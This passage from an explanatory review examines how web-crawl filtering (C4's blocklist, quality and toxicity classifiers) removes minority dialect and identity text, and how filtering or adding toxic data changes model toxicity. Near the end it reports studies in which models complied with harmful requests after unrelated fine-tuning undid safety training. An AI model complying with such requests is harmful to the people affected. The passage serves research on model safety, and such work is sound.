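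*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) reports much higher figures, but only for 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. Within that sample, C4's list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people (people who are not transgender). The 76.8% is therefore not the share of all sentences about transgender people that the list would remove.

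The list's higher share of flagged sentences about transgender people doesn't establish that it flags them more often than sentences about cisgender people. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each group and the list flags 50 in each. If the other filters flag another 50 of the cisgender sentences, the list accounts for 50 of 100 flagged sentences, or 50%. If they flag only 15 more of the transgender sentences, it accounts for 50 of 65, or 77%. The gap comes entirely from the other filters. Something like this could be happening in the real data, since two of the other three filters had lower rates for transgender mentions and the third flagged almost nothing in either group. To find out, we would need the list's flag rate among all sentences about each group.

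Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and decide which they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. This figure covers all four filters, not only C4's list. It does not estimate how often the filters are wrong in normal use, because the sample deliberately overrepresented sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Agreement between the two students was moderate (kappa = 0.46).

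### What to use instead

Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using blocklists to build datasets from web crawls. They argue that whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and in what setting, and that hateful writing can avoid every listed word. They also class the loss of minority text as an allocational harm, meaning that a group gets less of some benefit, in this case a model that works well on its language. This harm is a prediction, because the audit did not train any models.

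Dropping the blocklist does not necessarily restore the text it removed. Deas and colleagues classified only 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb, which never used the list, as African American English, less than half of C4's share. The share was 0.0009% in the educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. The samples contain many false positives, but the pattern suggests that other filters can remove at least as much of this text as a blocklist does.

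Deas and colleagues tested this with 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. They compared the average scores of 235,490 pages of African American English from RedPajama-v2 and an equal number in White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters scored the African American English pages lower, which makes removal more likely. But the team selected these pages using the tweet classifier, with a probability threshold of 0.8. When native speakers checked C4 texts that scored in that range, they found the dialect in fewer than a third. Some of the low-scoring pages may therefore have been lists of song titles, which a quality filter should reject.

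Quality filters are also a poor substitute if the aim is to remove abuse. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore raised the proportion of flagged text. The same study surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most recent ones disclose neither the filtering code nor its results, so it is hard to tell how many developers rely on such filters today.

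Quality filters may explain why some models handle queer slang badly. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing such slang from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles. They scored the sentences with the quality and toxicity filters for the Dolma corpus, and measured how well a small model trained on Dolma predicted them. The model did worse on terms with low quality scores, but its performance had no significant relationship with toxicity scores.

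Veloso and colleagues say only that quality filters "might be" to blame, and they are right to be cautious. Slang is informal and often rare, which could give it a low quality score and could also make it hard to predict even if the filter had never removed a page. Separating the two explanations would require training one model on the filtered pages and another on the unfiltered ones.

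## What the data does to models

Luccioni and Viviano counted hate speech in the crawl because a model trained on hateful text may reproduce it. Dodge and colleagues expected models to work less well for minorities because of the text the blocklist removed. Neither team trained a model to test these effects. A proper test of either effect needs at least two models that differ only in whether their training data included the hateful or removed text.

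### A bias in a model and a similar one in C4

Dodge and colleagues tested an existing model, UnifiedQA, which is a version of T5 that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to answer questions. Dodge and colleagues gave it 294,000 questions, each comparing two of 15 ethnicities and giving no basis for an answer. One describes an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asks which was a bad driver. Each unfavourable question like this has a partner that asks about something favourable.

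The model had to choose one of the two people. Dodge and colleagues counted a choice as positive for an ethnicity if the model picked the person of that ethnicity for a favourable question or the other person for an unfavourable one. An unbiased model would score about 50% for every group. UnifiedQA scored 67.1% for "Jewish" and 37.0% for "Arab". "African" was slightly lower, at 36.6%, but a text search for that word also finds "African-American", so the team used "Jewish" and "Arab" for the next step.

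Dodge et al. collected every paragraph in C4 that contained "Jewish" or "Arab" and counted the positive and negative words in it, using a list that scores words by sentiment. Of the sentiment words near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The direction matches the model's bias, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the list. With two other lists, it falls from 7.5 percentage points to 1.4 and 2.0. With only one pair of ethnicities, the direction would also match by chance half the time. Comparing all 15 would have been a much stronger test.

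The gap also varies between websites. It was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles (74.0% against 69.5%), but there was almost no gap in Al Jazeera articles (42.5% against 42.8%). Selecting sources might therefore reduce a model's bias, though Dodge and colleagues think it would be very hard to control many biases at once this way. Al Jazeera's figures also show a weakness of the method. Most of the sentiment words near mentions of both ethnicities were negative, presumably because the site reports a lot on war, and counting those words doesn't distinguish hostility towards a group from news of its members being killed.

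Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that C4 caused UnifiedQA's bias. The model's extra training on question-answering data could have created or strengthened it. To show that C4 was the cause, researchers would have to change the relevant text, retrain the model and repeat the questions.

The blocklist also left a gap in T5's vocabulary that makes the model split "sex" into two pieces. No such experiment is needed to establish this effect, because the gap existed before training began and training cannot have caused it. T5 can still read and write the word, and Dodge and colleagues did not measure whether the split makes it worse at answering questions about sexual health, for example.

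### Finishing a toxic page

Mendu and colleagues tested whether models continue harmful text. Their benchmark, HAVOC, consists of 10,376 snippets from web pages, each cut in two. They gave the first part of each snippet to six base models (models with no training after pretraining) from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, which wrote the next 200 tokens. The continuations were toxic 76% of the time when the opening was toxic, and 26.7% of the time across all openings, including harmless ones.

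The 76% figure is less striking than it sounds because Mendu and colleagues labelled the opening and continuation together, so the combined text could be labelled toxic even if the model added something harmless to a toxic opening. They also chose the cutting points to maximise the risk of a toxic continuation. The rate for safe openings was 9.6%, which is more informative about what models produce unprovoked, although the choice of cutting points affects it too.

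HAVOC doesn't isolate the training data as the cause either. A base model predicts how a page continues, and a toxic page usually continues to be toxic. The six models may even have trained on some of the test pages. HAVOC lacks a comparison model trained on the same data without the toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues leave that experiment to future work, but other teams have done versions of it.

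### Training without the toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on differently filtered data. They started with C4 without the blocklist, then filtered it with either the blocklist or, at several thresholds, Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on comments from online forums.

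The table gives the change relative to a model trained on the unfiltered version. Toxic output is an average over three tests in which the model continues a piece of text. Recognition is how well the model identifies toxic text after fine-tuning for that task.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
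| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Removing the least toxic text | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The filtering experiments by Longpre and colleagues are good evidence that toxic training text makes a model's output more toxic. Stricter filters reduce the output's toxicity more, while removing the least toxic text increases it. C4's blocklist also reduces toxicity, but filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 reduces it nearly as much and discards a third less text. That comparison somewhat favours Perspective, because Longpre and colleagues also used it to score the models' output.

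The filters reduce toxic output much less when the prompt is toxic. On such prompts, the blocklist lowered the toxicity score only from 84.6 to 74.7.

Quality filtering had the opposite effect. Keeping text that resembles Wikipedia and books raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, possibly because books contain a lot of profanity and sex. This result is less certain than the blocklist result because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, with values of 3.4 and 3.9 on one of the three tests. Using the higher baseline roughly halves the increase from quality filtering, but the blocklist would still cut toxic output by more than a fifth with either baseline.

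Toxicity filtering also lowered average performance on question answering, by 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 2.7% at 0.3, though Longpre and colleagues note that having less training text could explain this. *Dolma* (2024) reports that filtering out toxic content instead improved a 1.2-billion-parameter model's performance on standard tasks. A strict threshold, which removed 29% to 35% of the data, generally worked better than a lenient one that removed 5.5% to 7.3%. The developers chose the lenient one anyway because they needed the text.

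One likely reason for the conflict is that Dolma's filter removes single sentences and keeps the rest of the page, whereas Longpre and colleagues discarded whole documents. The two teams also used different classifiers and tests.

Two experiments from 2021 had already produced similar results on toxic output. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the final C4, after the blocklist, and on versions filtered further with Perspective. The probability that at least one of 25 unprompted passages was toxic fell from 0.16 to 0.04 under the strictest filter, which kept only 22% of the documents. Filtering the model's output instead of its training data reduced the probability to 0.01.

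*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) also found lower toxicity and slightly worse scores on language-modelling benchmarks after filtering. Part of that loss may be an artefact, since one benchmark contains words from standard blocklists.

### Do filtered models serve minorities worse?

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a large effect, but from detoxifying a model that was already trained. They applied several techniques to a medium-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. One technique, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on tweets mentioning minority identities.

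Stronger detoxification widened the gap between a model's perplexity on African American English and on White-aligned English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English, and at the strongest setting of one detoxification technique the ratio approached 400. Human raters also found that detoxified models wrote worse continuations in general, and worse still when the prompt was in African American English.

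Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used to train the techniques. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack. A technique trained on these labels therefore avoids the dialect and the identity words along with the abuse. C4's blocklist has a similar but cruder flaw. However, it filters the training data, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to it.

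Welbl and colleagues come closer to testing the blocklist's effect on models, because they filtered training data. They found that reducing toxicity made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. However, they filtered with Perspective, a toxicity classifier, and their corpus had already been through the blocklist.

Longpre and colleagues trained one model on C4 with the blocklist and one on C4 without it, the pair needed to test Dodge and colleagues' prediction. They tested both models on toxicity and question answering, but not on African American English or on text about gay and lesbian people. The prediction is plausible, and the experiments on other filters support it, but the size of the blocklist's own effect is unknown.

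### Adding toxic text on purpose

Toxic training text might even help if developers are going to detoxify the model after pretraining anyway. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and trained each version twice.

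Their reasoning concerns how a network stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in its internal space, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that its direction is at right angles to all the others, so an engineer can suppress the concept without disturbing anything else. A value near 1 means that it almost coincides with another concept. In a toy network, a rare concept became less entangled as the training data included more examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen plenty of it should be easier to detoxify.

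The results mostly agree. The table shows the average toxicity score, from 0 to 100, that Perspective gave the models' continuations of prompts from the ToxiGen dataset. Steering pushes the model's internal state away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference training (here, DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

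| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without intervention, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as Longpre and colleagues' results would suggest. After steering or preference training, it was much less toxic than the clean model. Supervised fine-tuning made hardly any difference. Strong steering also impaired the 4chan model's prediction of ordinary text more than the clean model's, so the lowest toxicity score in the table came with worse text prediction.

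Li and colleagues overstate their result when they claim a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. The 4chan model trained on more text in total, and they had no comparison model with the same amount of harmless forum text added. They acknowledge that the 10% optimum is specific to their small models. 4chan posts are also very different from the medical and legal pages that C4's blocklist removed, so the experiment doesn't show whether restoring those pages would help.

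### What later safety training hides

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how often models complied with harmful requests after several stages of training. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a corpus made up largely of FineWeb-Edu. Each model then went through ordinary safety training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and finally fine-tuning on school mathematics.

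After safety training, all the models looked similarly safe. Training them further on mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, undid much of this. The model pretrained on unfiltered data then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, so the safety training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it. Maini and colleagues describe the rates before the mathematics training as near zero, but they also say that this model's rate nearly quadrupled, which implies that it started at about 10%.

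A model pretrained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, more than a model pretrained on unfiltered data. Its compliance therefore can't be simple imitation of harmful pages. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Rewriting some of the harmful pages to explain the danger and adding them to the safe pages lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding refusal examples brought it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons brought it to 20.0%.

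The two teams measured different things at different stages of training, so their results don't necessarily conflict, though they seem to. Longpre and colleagues scored offensive language before any safety training, whereas Maini and colleagues counted compliance with harmful requests after two further rounds of training. These measures can differ because a model can explain how to commit fraud without using offensive language. Model size explains little of the disagreement, since all the models in these filtering experiments had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, but it limits how far any of the results apply to today's much larger models.

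Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the same data and model size but varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* All of them had also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, so this is not an independent replication. They introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. With ordinary text generation, the model that saw only safe pages throughout was the least safe of the four, even before any safety training.

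The result shows that filtering alone is worse than filtering combined with explicit lessons about harm. It doesn't show that leaving the harmful pages in would have been better, because none of the four models trained on the raw versions. It therefore doesn't directly conflict with the earlier filtering experiments, though it may appear to.

Developers differ on how much unsafe text to remove from pretraining data. According to the survey *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), Meta deliberately left some in Llama 2's pretraining data, partly so that the model would be better at detecting hate speech. Meta warned that such a model needs careful safety training afterwards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual and other "not safe for work" content out of the pretraining data, then training a separate copy of the model for safety and using it as one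 of two teachers for the final model.
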